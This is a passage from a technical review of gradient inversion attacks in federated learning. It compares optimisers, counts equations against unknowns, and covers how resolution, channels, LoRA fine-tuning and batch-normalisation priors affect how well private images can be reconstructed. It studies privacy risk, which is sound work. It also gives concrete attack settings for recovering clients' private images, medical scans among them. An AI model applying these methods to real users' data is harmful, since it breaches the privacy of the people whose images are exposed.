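| 20 | 0.2128 |
| 40 | 0.0050 |
| 80 | 0.0004 |
| 90 | 213.8976 |
| 100 to 290 | 213.8976 |

The attack worked very well for 80 iterations. Then, within ten iterations, the distance rose to almost twice its starting value and stayed exactly the same at every later reading. Zhu replied that this was probably an issue with L-BFGS and that he was testing Adam, "which is more robust".

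PyTorch's code suggests how L-BFGS could jump away from the solution and then freeze. Close to the solution, the slopes are small and nearly equal from one step to the next, so rounding errors can distort their difference, *y*, which L-BFGS uses to estimate curvature. A distorted estimate may produce a long step, and without a line search, nothing prevents L-BFGS from taking it. The freeze afterwards is consistent with a flat region, because Zhu and colleagues used sigmoid in their image networks, and a sigmoid is almost flat for large inputs. If the long step gave the pixels extreme values, the slopes may have fallen below the threshold at which PyTorch returns without taking a step. The log contains only the distances, so it isn't enough to confirm this.

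A search that ends at 213.9 after passing through 0.0004 had already found a far better answer, which rules out a lack of information in the gradient as the cause of the divergence. An attacker who saved the best image so far would have lost little or nothing.

Another user reported solving the same problem by deleting the line that sets the random seed, so that each run starts from a different dummy image. One user's report is weak evidence, but Wei and colleagues also found the attack highly sensitive to the seed. With the same seed, the attack was more stable when the dummy image was a repeating pattern rather than noise across the whole image.

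Replacing ReLU was not enough to make L-BFGS reliable on a deep network. Two other users in the thread could not get the attack to work on a ResNet, although one had already replaced ReLU with sigmoid and removed the strides, as the paper prescribes. Geiping and colleagues write that the 2019 paper discusses deeper networks but gives "no tangible results" for them.

### What happens when attackers change the optimiser

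Geiping and colleagues tested how the optimiser affects their attack by changing one part of the attack at a time. The standard version uses Adam, compares only the directions of the gradients, and adds a mild preference for smooth images. In the first version of their paper, this attack reached a PSNR of 19.36 decibels on an untrained convolutional network. Replacing Adam with L-BFGS lowered the PSNR to −2.40 decibels.

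Both numbers are absolute PSNR values, not changes from a baseline, and PSNR can be negative. If valid pixel values range from 0 to 1, −2.40 decibels corresponds to a mean squared error of about 1.7. The mean squared error between two images within that range cannot exceed 1, so some reconstructed pixels must have left it, which is a sign of divergence rather than a stall.

In the same test, plain gradient descent scored −2.34, practically the same as L-BFGS. Gradient descent uses no curvature estimate, so a bad curvature estimate cannot explain its failure. Adam probably did better because it scales the step for each pixel, which protects it from very steep or very shallow slopes. Later attackers who replaced L-BFGS with Adam therefore both removed the curvature estimate and gained better step sizes, and this comparison suggests that the step sizes mattered a great deal.

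A later version of the paper repeats the test on a trained ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images. Adam scored 20.12 decibels and L-BFGS scored 5.13. A plain mid-grey image would always score at least 6, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey. So L-BFGS did worse on average than guessing a plain grey image without any attack. Keeping Adam but replacing the directional comparison with squared distance lowered the score to 15.13. The choice of optimiser made the larger difference, but the choice of distance also mattered.

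L-BFGS works very well on a network that suits it. Geiping and colleagues compared their full attack with the older combination of L-BFGS and squared distance on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They allowed L-BFGS 16 restarts because it often fails from a bad starting point.

| Network | L-BFGS and squared distance | Adam attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth LeNet, untrained | 46.25 dB | 18.00 dB |
| Smooth LeNet, trained | 13.24 dB | 18.08 dB |
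| ResNet20-4, untrained | 10.29 dB | 19.83 dB |
| ResNet20-4, trained | 6.90 dB | 13.95 dB |

On the untrained LeNet, which has sigmoid activations and no strides, L-BFGS outperformed the Adam attack by 28 decibels. Its reconstructions were nearly perfect, while Adam's were only recognisable. One would expect this from a method that exploits curvature when the curvature is well behaved.

Training the same LeNet lowered the L-BFGS score by 33 decibels. The activation function did not change, so ReLU did not cause the drop. One possible reason is that gradients are much smaller in trained networks, as Geiping and colleagues found. If every entry of the two gradients is 100 times smaller, the squared distance and its slopes are 10,000 times smaller, and an optimiser with fixed stopping thresholds like PyTorch's may stop while the image is still wrong. The Adam attack compares only the gradients'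 directions, so their size hardly affects it, and its score on LeNet did not change. This explanation is untested, and training also changes the shape of the distance function in other ways.

Wei and colleagues reached the opposite verdict on the two optimisers. They tried both on faces from LFW, using their patterned starting images, and chose L-BFGS for all their other experiments. In their comparison of complete attacks on small images, the two that used L-BFGS needed far fewer iterations:

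| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Iterations | Success on LFW | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL (L-BFGS, patterned start) | 97.3% | 28.3 | 100% | 25 |
| 2019 attack (L-BFGS, random start) | 75.4% | 114.5 | 85.7% | 69.2 |
| Geiping and colleagues (Adam) | 95.8% | 6,725 | 97.4% | 4,527 |

Even if each L-BFGS iteration took the full 20 internal steps, CPL needed at most about 570 steps on CIFAR-10, less than a tenth as many as the Adam attack. All the images in this comparison were 32 by 32 pixels. The attacks differ in more than the optimiser, so the table doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect, but it does show that L-BFGS can be quick and reliable when it starts from a suitable image.

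Some runs that appeared to stall in these experiments only needed more iterations. From a random start, L-BFGS recovered 35.6% of the CIFAR-10 images within 100 iterations and 75.4% within 300. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 23% and 85%.

The same paper gives some evidence against a fixed size limit for L-BFGS. CPL reconstructed faces at 128 by 128 pixels, but the patterned start was not the only reason, because Wei and colleagues also doubled the number of feature channels in every convolutional layer for the larger images. Random starts could also succeed at that size, but patterned starts cut the number of iterations by a factor of three to four. Wei and colleagues also show the attack on a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels. This is only one example, but the image has 64 times as many pixels as the 64 by 64 limit.

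### When Adam does no better

A recent experiment on medical images shows that a better optimiser can leave much of the problem unsolved. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that several hospitals could train together to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, which doctors use to plan radiotherapy. The private images were MRI slices of 256 by 256 pixels with one input channel. The network had about 27 million weights and was a U-Net, which shrinks an image and then enlarges it.

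Raggio and colleagues made the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice. They computed the gradient on one slice instead of the system's usual eight, and restricted the search to the part of the slice that contains the patient's anatomy. They then minimised the squared distance used in the 2019 attack, once with L-BFGS and once with Adam, for 30,000 iterations each.

L-BFGS was slower and less stable than Adam, and the gradient distance stopped falling after about 10,000 iterations. Even with Adam, the reconstructions were poor. The uniform starting image took on the rough outline of the anatomy within the first 5,000 iterations and did not visibly improve after 15,000. The reconstructions reached an SSIM of 0.16 and a PSNR of 11 decibels, and they showed no detail that could identify a patient.

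Adam also failed to recover the slices, so L-BFGS was not the only obstacle. Raggio and colleagues suspect the U-Net's batch normalisation layers, among other things. The distance between gradients may also be hard to minimise for this network, which uses ReLU in one half and leaky ReLU in the other. Valadi and colleagues found failures in other large networks that they call "a property of the objective, not of the optimizer". Another possibility is that the gradient doesn't uniquely determine the slice.

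The experiment doesn't settle whether the search failed or the gradient fits many images. Raggio and colleagues don't report how close to zero the distance came, which would help to tell these apart. Adam's learning rate may also have contributed to the standstill, because it fell to a tenth after 10,000 iterations and to a hundredth after 20,000. The result doesn't establish the most an attacker could do. Raggio and colleagues call their set-up an upper bound on the risk because a batch of one is the easiest case, but they tried only the 2019 objective, without the directional comparison or the smoothness penalty that Geiping and colleagues had added six years earlier.

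## Why do more pixels make inversion harder, and do more channels?

A larger image gives the attacker more values to find, while a convolutional layer has the same number of weight gradients at any image size. In most experiments this makes inversion harder. How much harder depends on the network's layers, and the total number of weights predicts it poorly. Extra input channels also add unknown values, but they add weights to the first layer too, and almost no studies have measured the effect of channels separately.

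### Counting unknowns and equations

Every pixel value is an unknown, and every entry of the observed gradient is an equation that the private image must satisfy. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* explains the effect of resolution by the unknowns alone: more pixels mean more variables to optimise. The supply of equations matters too. Here is the count for colour images and a first layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3:

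| Image size | Unknown values | First-layer weight gradients | Unknowns per gradient entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,728 | 1.78 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1,728 | 7.11 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,728 | 87.1 |

A convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position, so the gradient entry for one weight is a sum over all positions. Each term is the pixel value under that weight multiplied by the error signal at that position. The attacker sees only the sum, which at a stride of 1 has 1,024 terms for a 32 by 32 image and 50,176 terms for a 224 by 224 image.

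Even at 32 by 32, the first layer's gradient has too few entries to determine the image, so the attacker needs the later layers. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, worked out a way to count what those layers contribute. (This is Junyi Zhu, not Ligeng Zhu, who led the 2019 paper.) They count the constraints on each layer's input:

- Gradient constraints, one for each of the layer's weights.
- Weight constraints, one for each value the layer outputs. Once the attacker has worked out an output value from the later layers, it is a known weighted sum of the layer's inputs. If ReLU has set the output to zero, the constraint is lost, because any negative sum would give the same zero.
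- Virtual constraints, which come from earlier layers. If an earlier layer has more outputs than inputs, its outputs can't vary independently, and this restricts what can enter the layers after it.

Subtracting all of these from the number of input values gives what Zhu and Blaschko call the rank analysis index:

RA = |x| − |W| − |z| − |V|

Here |x| is the number of values entering the layer, |W| the number of weights, |z| the number of outputs and |V| the approximate number of virtual constraints. A positive index means there are too few constraints for a complete reconstruction, while a negative index means one is possible if the constraints are independent. The layer with the highest index limits the whole attack.

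Zhu and Blaschko compared the index with the mean squared error of gradient matching on five small networks, using CIFAR-10 images. The two networks with negative indices (−484 and −208) had errors of 0.000000004 and 0.00027. The other three had indices of 316, 405 and 405, and errors of 0.013, 0.056 and 0.063. Five networks are a small sample, but among them the error was always larger when the index was higher.

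The same formula shows when image size matters. The first layer has no earlier layers and so no virtual constraints. If it has C input channels, F feature channels and a stride of s, its index for an image of H by W pixels is

RA = HW · (C − F/s²) − |W|

If F/s² is at least C, the layer outputs at least as many values as it takes in, so enlarging the image creates no shortage of output values. Otherwise, the shortage grows with the number of pixels, while the number of weights that could make up for it stays the same.

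Suppose the first layer has only eight 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 2. Each pixel of a colour image adds three unknowns but only two output values, so one unknown per pixel must be determined from the layer's 216 weight gradients. These are enough for a 14 by 14 image (196 remaining unknowns) but not for a 16 by 16 image (256). At 64 by 64 the attacker is 3,880 equations short, and at 224 by 224 almost 50,000 short. This network would have a size limit that no optimiser could overcome without a prior. A first layer with 64 filters and a stride of 1 has no such limit, because it outputs 64 values for every three inputs.

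### Why the total number of weights does not settle it

ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer classifier, has about 11.7 million weights, so its gradient gives about 78 equations for each unknown in a 224 by 224 colour image. If only the number of equations mattered, one gradient would determine a colour image of nearly 2,000 by 2,000 pixels.

Many of these equations are redundant. In the standard ResNet-18, about 8.4 million of the weights are in the last group of convolutional layers. By then, strides and pooling (which replaces neighbouring values with their maximum or average) have reduced the image to 50,176 values. The gradients of those last layers depend on the image only through these values, so the 8.4 million equations can fix at most 50,176 independent quantities, a third of the number of pixel values. The attacker has to get the remaining detail from the earlier layers, which have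 far fewer weights.

Zhu and Blaschko likewise found that, on their small networks, adding weights to later layers did not help the attacker when a layer close to the image had too few constraints. They conclude that the architecture matters more than the number of parameters. They tested this on a narrow ResNet-18 with the attack of Geiping and colleagues. Removing the skip connection (a shortcut that carries a block's input past the block) from the third block raised the index substantially and nearly tripled the reconstruction error, while removing the one from the eighth block left the index unchanged and the error about the same. Neither change made the classifier less accurate.

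Deeper networks also have more weights, but they do not seem to leak more. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues got worse results from a ResNet-50 with a single image than from a ResNet-18 with a batch of 64, although ResNet-50 has more than twice as many weights. They think complicated networks give the search more local minima to get stuck in. By contrast, Geiping and colleagues, who designed the attack both groups used, reported that it degrades very little with depth, and they recovered some recognisable photographs through a ResNet-152.

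Independent equations can still be hard to solve. Geiping and colleagues note that when a network has more weights than the image has pixels, the difficulty of recovering the image depends on how nonlinear and how well conditioned the equations are. For example, the equations a + b = 2 and a + 1.001b = 2.001 are poorly conditioned. Their solution is a = 1, b = 1, but if the last number changes to 2.002, the solution becomes a = 0, b = 2. An error of 0.001 in the data therefore changes each unknown by 1. The condition number measures how strongly a system can amplify errors in this way.

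A high condition number doesn't always mean that an attack will fail, however. Zhu and Blaschko attacked two versions of LeNet, both by gradient matching and by solving the layers' equations with algebra:

| Activation | Condition number, first layer | Error of gradient matching | Error of algebraic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 18,000 | 0.00000004 | 0.00011 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1,200 | 0.052 | 0.00000000015 |

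As expected, the algebraic attack did better on the well-conditioned leaky ReLU network, but gradient matching did far worse. The algebraic attack recovered the image from that network's gradient, so the gradient evidently determined the image almost exactly. Gradient matching's poor result was therefore due to its search method.

A system of nonlinear equations can also have several solutions, no matter how many equations it contains. For a two-class network with ReLU or leaky ReLU, Zhu and Blaschko showed that a much fainter copy of the private image can have exactly the same gradient. When they started gradient matching near this "twin", it converged to the twin instead of the original.

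### Input channels

Going from a greyscale image to a colour one triples the unknowns. It also triples the weights in the first layer, because each filter needs a separate grid of weights for each input channel. For a 32 by 32 image and 64 filters, the unknowns rise from 1,024 to 3,072 and the weight gradients from 576 to 1,728, so there are 1.78 unknowns per weight gradient in both cases. By this measure colour makes no difference, whereas doubling the image's height and width quadruples the ratio.

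Adding input channels does not enlarge the rest of the network. The 64 filters produce 64 feature values at each position whether the image has one channel or three, so the attacker has 64 output values per unknown for a greyscale image and about 21 for a colour one, which is still a large surplus. In the formula for the first layer's index, a shortage can arise only when the number of input channels C exceeds F/s², where F is the number of filters and s is the stride. With 64 filters and a stride of 1, that means more than 64 channels. A photograph has three channels and a set of MRI contrasts perhaps four, but a hyperspectral image, which records light in a hundred or more narrow bands, could exceed the limit.

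In a three-dimensional scan, extra slices can act like extra channels or like extra resolution, depending on the network's design. A scan of 128 slices, each 128 by 128 pixels, has about 2.1 million values. If a network treats the slices as 128 input channels, a layer of 64 filters, each 3 by 3, has 73,728 weights. That gives 28 unknowns per gradient entry, the same as for a single slice, but the layer also reduces the 128 values at each position to 64, which leaves the attacker almost a million constraints short. If the network instead slides 64 filters of 3 by 3 by 3 through the scan, the layer has only 1,728 weights, or about 1,200 unknowns per gradient entry, but it outputs 64 values for each input value.

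These are only counts, and there is very little evidence to check them against. Zhu and Blaschko attacked networks of the same design using colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and greyscale digits from MNIST. Gradient matching had an error of 0.050 for the photographs and 0.00042 for the digits. But the digits are also simpler pictures, the same problem as in Usynin and colleagues' comparison, so the gap of more than a hundredfold can't be attributed to the channels. By Zhu and Blaschko's count, this network has enough constraints to determine the photographs, so a shortage of equations is unlikely to explain the larger error.

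Medical images often have unusual numbers of channels, so they could help show whether extra channels make inversion harder. *Differentially private federated deep learning for multi-site medical image segmentation* (2021) tested an attack on a network that assigns a label to every pixel. The attacker received both the gradient and the segmentation mask, which is the map of correct labels. On more complex models, the attack failed without the mask. The label in this task is itself an image, so an attacker who lacks it has at least one more unknown for every pixel. But this result concerns labels and doesn't show what extra input channels do.

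The single-contrast MRI slices that Raggio and colleagues failed to recover had only one channel, so extra channels can't explain that failure either. There seems to be no published experiment that varies only the number of input channels in multispectral, multi-contrast or volumetric images.

### Feature channels

Making the layers wider usually helps the attacker. Geiping and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks of different widths, using ten CIFAR-10 images. As the number of feature channels rose from 16 to 128, the PSNR rose from 19 to almost 23 decibels, so the mean squared error fell by more than half. Results also varied more between runs on wider networks, so the attacker had to restart the search several times to get the better reconstructions. They conclude that a wider network takes more computation to attack but doesn't make the client safer.

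Counting equations and unknowns would suggest this. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the number of weights in the first layer and roughly quadruples it in the later convolutional layers, but the number of unknowns in the image stays the same. So when Wei and colleagues doubled their network's width for faces at 128 by 128, they gave the attacker more equations as well as more unknowns.

Narrowing a layer hurts some attacks more than others. When Zhu and Blaschko cut the second layer of their network to 20 feature channels, the error of their algebraic attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.010 to 1.4, while that of gradient matching rose only from 0.050 to 0.053. Gradient matching compares the gradients of all layers at once and so implicitly uses virtual constraints, which the algebraic attack did not use.

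Wider networks tend to leak more, but Usynin and colleagues saw reconstruction fail at 256 feature channels. They used L-BFGS, so the search may have failed even though the gradient contained more information.

### A bound that grows with the image

Guo and colleagues tried to express the effect of image size in a theorem. It concerns an attacker who runs gradient descent for I steps:

‖x̂ − x\*‖ ≤ (1 − μ/(μ + L))ᴵ · ‖x̂₀ − x\*‖ + κ · √(2BCHW(μ + L)) / μ

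Here x\* is the private batch, x̂₀ the starting guess and x̂ the reconstruction. The batch has B images, each with C channels and H by W pixels. The constants μ and L are the lowest and highest curvature of the attacker's objective, and κ limits how far the objective's slope, computed from one round of training, can differ from its average over several rounds.

The first term shrinks towards zero as the attacker takes more steps. The second remains, and it is proportional to the square root of B × C × H × W, the total number of unknowns. If the other constants stay the same, it changes as follows:

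| Change | Unknowns | Second term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Double the batch | × 2 | × 1.41 |
| One input channel to three | × 3 | × 1.73 |
| Double the side of the image | × 4 | × 2 |
| 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 | × 49 | × 7 |

These ratios do not predict how much worse an attack will do. The theorem assumes that the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere. Like the bound for CPL, it therefore needs a single valley, which gradient matching lacks. ReLU's jumps also mean that no finite L exists. The convexity assumption also removes the problem that the theorem should explain. The private image has a matching distance of zero, so it would lie at the bottom of the valley if there were only one and the attacker used no prior. Gradient descent with a suitable step size would then always find it, at any resolution.

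The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error. A higher bound allows a larger error but doesn't guarantee one, so the theorem can't prove that an attack on a large image must fail.

The factor √(BCHW) comes from an unnecessary step in the proof. Guo and colleagues need to bound the length of a vector, the difference between two slopes. They write this length as the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, which is larger, and then bound that sum by √(BCHW) times κ. But they defined κ as a bound on the length, so the proof also works with κ alone. The bound could still depend on image size through κ. If the two slopes differ by a similar amount at every pixel, κ grows with the square root of the number of pixel values.

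Even then, the theorem would not imply a lower PSNR for larger images. The error on its left-hand side combines the errors at all pixels, so it grows with the square root of the number of pixels when every pixel is wrong by the same amount. PSNR depends on the average squared error per pixel, which does not change in that case.

### Resolution and batch size in experiments

The same paper's experiments are better evidence. Guo and colleagues ran the attack of Geiping and colleagues on ResNet-18 with 64 images from each dataset. They used Adam for 24,000 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell to a tenth of its value three times. ImageNet, the source of the large images, is a collection of photographs in many classes. These are the PSNR values, in decibels, for an untrained network:

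| Dataset | Image size | Batch of 1 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 22.03 | 12.59 | 12.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 21.39 | 16.72 | 14.99 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 15.75 | 12.32 | 12.17 |

For single images, going from CIFAR-100 (32 by 32 pixels) to ImageNet (224 by 224 pixels) lowered the PSNR by 5.6 decibels, which corresponds to a mean squared error nearly four times as large. The SSIM fell from 0.74 to 0.40, and the LPIPS rose from 0.06 to 0.59. The attack still recovered something from the larger images, but much less than from the smaller ones.

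The attack may get harder as the total number of unknowns grows, whether they come from more images or from larger ones, but that number doesn't explain all the differences in scores. A batch of 64 CIFAR-100 images has 196,608 unknowns and one ImageNet photograph has 150,528, and their scores are close, at 14.99 and 15.75. A batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images has as many unknowns as the CIFAR-100 batch but scored only 12.47. Guo and colleagues attribute this lower score to repeated labels. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and images of the same class have similar gradients, which are hard to separate. In batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the PSNR was 19.95 when two images shared a class and 14.03 when all four did.

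The comparison between datasets does not isolate the effect of resolution, because the image content and the attack's settings also differed. The penalty that favours smooth images had a weight of 0.01 for CIFAR and 0.000001 for ImageNet, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Guo and colleagues also resized ImageNet photographs and attacked them at several resolutions and batch sizes. Doubling the resolution lowered the quality more than doubling the batch did, and they conclude that resolution has the greater effect. However, doubling the resolution doubles both height and width, so it quadruples the number of pixels to recover, while doubling the batch only doubles it. A fairer comparison would be between doubling the resolution and quadrupling the batch. The finding is useful to someone choosing between the two settings, but it doesn't show that pixels added by enlarging an image are harder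 to recover than pixels added by including another image in the batch. Some of the decline may also come from stopping the search too early, since an attack that finishes within 24,000 steps on a small image may need more on a large one.

Resolution had a similar effect on other attacks that Guo and colleagues tested, including one in which an active server isolates a single image's gradient and then runs gradient matching on it. It did not have this effect on Robbing the Fed, an attack in which the server inserts a fully connected layer in front of the network. With 1,000 neurons in that layer, the attack recovered all 64 ImageNet photographs at batch sizes up to 32, and 61 of the 64 at a batch size of 64. At that batch size, it recovered 60 of 64 CIFAR-10 images.

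Each neuron in the inserted layer has its own weight for every pixel value, so a larger image also gives the attacker more equations. This suggests that image size is a problem mainly when the network reuses its weights and the attacker has to search for the image.

Convolutional networks don't always prevent the reconstruction of larger images either. In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025), a partly algebraic attack on a version of LeNet reconstructed 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs almost perfectly.

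### When clients train only a few weights

Clients that adapt a large existing model often use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of its weights. This gives the server fewer equations, because it receives gradients only for the weights being trained.

The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices. The client trains only these two matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix, which has 589,824 weights, a rank-8 LoRA trains a 768 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 768 matrix. Together they have 12,288 weights, or about 2% as many.

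Guo and colleagues attacked vision transformers fine-tuned in this way. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The attack adjusts the weights of an image generator until the generated image has the right gradient, and it adds penalties for rough images and for mismatched patches. Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers can breach privacy for low-resolution images but fail for high-resolution ones. Their scores for single images on the ViT-Base model are less clear-cut:

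| Dataset | Image size | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 13.96 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 13.61 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| CelebA (faces) | 64 × 64 | 10.27 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 12.38 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The CIFAR images came out best on every measure. But Guo and colleagues count the CelebA faces among the successes and ImageNet as the failure, although the faces scored worse than ImageNet on both PSNR and LPIPS. Resolution therefore can't be the only factor. They saw the same decline with size when they resized ImageNet photographs, which supports their conclusion better than the comparison between datasets does. They also found that smaller pre-trained models leaked less, perhaps because their LoRA matrices have fewer weights.

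A newer attack recovers larger images from LoRA gradients, with some help from the server. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, attacked a smaller transformer, ViT-Small, and found that different starting points led to different images with nearly the same gradient as the private one. The patches were often in the wrong places. A transformer represents each patch's position with a positional embedding, a list of numbers added to the patch. These embeddings normally stay fixed in LoRA fine-tuning, so the client sends no gradient for them.

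Badiya and colleagues had the server prescribe a model with additional, trainable positional embeddings in every block after the first. The client then sends their gradients too, and these contain information about the position of each patch. The attacker also used an image generator trained on similar pictures. For single images, the PSNR rose as follows:

| Dataset | Image size | Without the extra embeddings | With them |
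|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 15.77 | 25.91 |
| Stanford Cars | 64 × 64 | 9.04 | 20.78 |
| CelebA | 128 × 128 | 11.71 | 19.54 |

On CIFAR-10 the gain was just as large with a LoRA of rank 16 as with one of rank 128, so a small number of gradient entries can be enough if they contain the right information. Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture and then follows the protocol. But it chooses an architecture that leaks more, which makes it closer to an active server in the sense used here. They argue that clients would accept the change because it also makes the model more accurate. Their largest images were 128 by 128 pixels, so it is unknown whether the extra embeddings would also make the attack work on ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224.

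## How did later attacks reach 224 by 224 pixels?

Later attackers changed the optimiser and the measure of distance, and gave the search extra information about the image. Geiping and colleagues recovered single ImageNet photographs in 2020. From 2021, attackers also recovered photographs from whole batches, relying much more on extra information, above all batch normalisation statistics. At this size, the attacks produce recognisable pictures rather than the near-copies that the 2019 attack made of small images. Some attacks also need information that a server may not have.

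### A new objective for single images

Geiping and colleagues assumed an honest-but-curious server that already knows the label. Their attack looks for the dummy image *x′* that minimises

1 − (G(x′) · g) / (‖G(x′)‖ ‖g‖) + α TV(x′), with every pixel between 0 and 1

As before, *g* is the client's gradient and *G(x′)* is the dummy image's gradient. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The constant α sets the weight of this term and is 0.01 by default.

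The cosine term changes the shape of the objective. Geiping and colleagues argue that a gradient's length mainly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction can carry much more information about the image. An invented network with two weights shows how length can mislead the search. Suppose the network already fits the private image well, so the client sends a short gradient, (0.03, 0.04), and the attacker compares two dummy images:

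| Dummy gradient | Squared distance | 1 − cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 24.5 | 0 |
| (0.04, −0.03) | 0.005 | 1 |

The first dummy gradient points in the same direction as the client's gradient and the second is at a right angle to it, yet the first scores far worse on squared distance. Squared distance therefore favours any image that the network already fits well, even if it looks nothing like the private one. Cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length, so it uses slightly less information, but it can make the search easier.

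The second change is that Geiping and colleagues give the optimiser, Adam, only the sign of each pixel's slope (+1 or −1), so a few very steep slopes can't distort its averages. This technique is common in research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. If a pixel's sign keeps flipping, its average is close to zero and the pixel hardly moves, so the image can still settle precisely. The attack runs for up to 24,000 steps.

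Total variation is a prior that favours the smoother of two images whose gradients match about equally well. In the ablation on CIFAR-10, removing it lowered the PSNR by 0.16 decibels, well within the margin of error, whereas the cosine term raised the PSNR by about 5 decibels and Adam by about 15. Geiping and colleagues call the benefit of signed slopes minor too. These tests used images of 32 by 32 pixels, so they don't show how much each part matters at 224 by 224, where there are 49 times as many unknowns and a prior could be more useful.

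An attacker can also restart the search from new random noise and keep the best result. Geiping and colleagues write that restarts improve the attack moderately but take much more computation.

### Shifted and restyled photographs

Geiping and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 networks fully trained on ImageNet. They chose photographs by their position in the dataset, for example every thousandth one, rather than by how well the attack worked on them. The results were uneven. The attack clearly recovered two photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, but almost nothing of a black swan. It reconstructed a German shepherd very well and a giant panda well but in the wrong place. The writing on an ambulance remained illegible, and the petals on a flower could not be counted.

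In reconstructions from trained networks, details shifted towards what is typical of the class. A capercaillie, a large grouse, got bluer feathers, and an owl got larger eyes. Few objects stayed in their original position, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, the random changes made to training images so that a network learns to ignore details such as an object's position.

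They tested the loss of position by changing a network's padding, the values it adds around the edge of an image. Most networks add zeros, which mark where the edge is. With circular padding, the left edge continues at the right edge, and the network they built with it responds identically wherever the object is. They recovered a good picture from the network with zero padding, but the object was split apart in the picture from the network with circular padding. All shifted copies of an image have the same gradient in the circular network, so no optimiser could find the original position.

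Shifts also make PSNR a poor measure of reconstruction quality. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions from a trained ResNet looked better than those from an untrained one, although their PSNR was about 6 decibels lower.

Geiping and colleagues also attacked a batch of 100 CIFAR-100 images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but the objects in the five best were still recognisable. They did not report attacking a batch of ImageNet photographs.

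### GradInversion and batches of photographs

In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) attacked batches of 8 to 48 ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. Their attack, GradInversion, ran for 20,000 steps with Adam on a ResNet-50.

The attack by Yin and colleagues first finds the labels, using an adapted version of Zhao and colleagues' sign rule. Averaging over a batch can hide a negative entry, because other images add positive values to the same row of the last layer's gradient. The attack therefore ranks the classes by the most negative entry in each row instead of by the row's sum. In batches of 96 validation images, this ranking found 98.1% of the labels, compared with 82.1% when using the sum.

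The rule works only if no class occurs twice in a batch. Yin and colleagues expect this to hold for random batches much smaller than the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but it often fails for batches of 48. If all classes are equally common, about 68% of random batches of that size contain a repeat, compared with about 3% of batches of 8.

With the labels fixed, the attack minimises the distance between the gradients, plus several penalties. The most important penalty uses batch normalisation:

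R_BN = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x′) − μₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x′) − σ²ₗ‖

Here μₗ(x′) and σ²ₗ(x′) are the means and variances of the feature channels at layer *l* when the dummy batch passes through the network, and μₗ and σ²ₗ are their target values. In some distributed systems, clients send the exact statistics of the current batch with the gradient, which gives the attacker additional equations that the private images must satisfy. If they don't, the attacker can use the running averages stored in the model, which describe only what training images are like in general.

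The second addition is a penalty that keeps each of several parallel searches close to their combined image. Searches that start from different noise tend to produce the same features in slightly different places, so GradInversion runs eight searches and averages their images. After 5,000 steps, it also starts to align the images with the average before combining them, and it repeats this every 100 steps.

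Yin and colleagues added these parts one at a time for batches of eight:

| Attack | Gradient distance | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 8.625 | 9.96 dB | 1.351 |
| Gradient matching only | 4.190 | 10.75 dB | 0.919 |
| With image priors | 3.206 | 12.06 dB | 0.655 |
| With agreement on a plain average | 2.918 | 12.26 dB | 0.578 |
| With agreement after alignment | 2.685 | 12.93 dB | 0.484 |

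The gradient distance fell with each new term, although these terms don't measure it. If gradient matching alone had found its best solution, adding other goals could not have produced a closer match. Gradient matching alone evidently stopped at a distance of 4.190, even though images with a distance of 2.685 or less existed. So at least part of the failure at this size came from the search rather than a lack of information in the gradient.

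The final images were still far from the originals when compared pixel by pixel. Even after Yin and colleagues aligned the images, the PSNR was only 3 decibels above that of the starting noise, so the attack had halved the mean squared error. The improvement in LPIPS was much larger.

To find out how many private images could be identified, they looked for each reconstruction's nearest neighbour in the original dataset. At a batch size of 48, the nearest neighbour was the correct image for roughly 67 of the 240 images tested (about 28%). They compared images using a network's features, so this isn't the share a person would recognise. When they picked the image with the largest gradient from each class, the share nearly doubled.

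The reconstructions also had typical faults. A diver and a bird disappeared from their pictures, and text and digits were blurred. Human faces had realistic eyes, noses and mouths in the wrong places, perhaps because classifying ImageNet images requires little knowledge of how a face is arranged.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The main ones use exact batch statistics and a ResNet-50 that had first learned its features without labels. The same paper compares some alternatives, again for batches of eight:

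| Attack | Network | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
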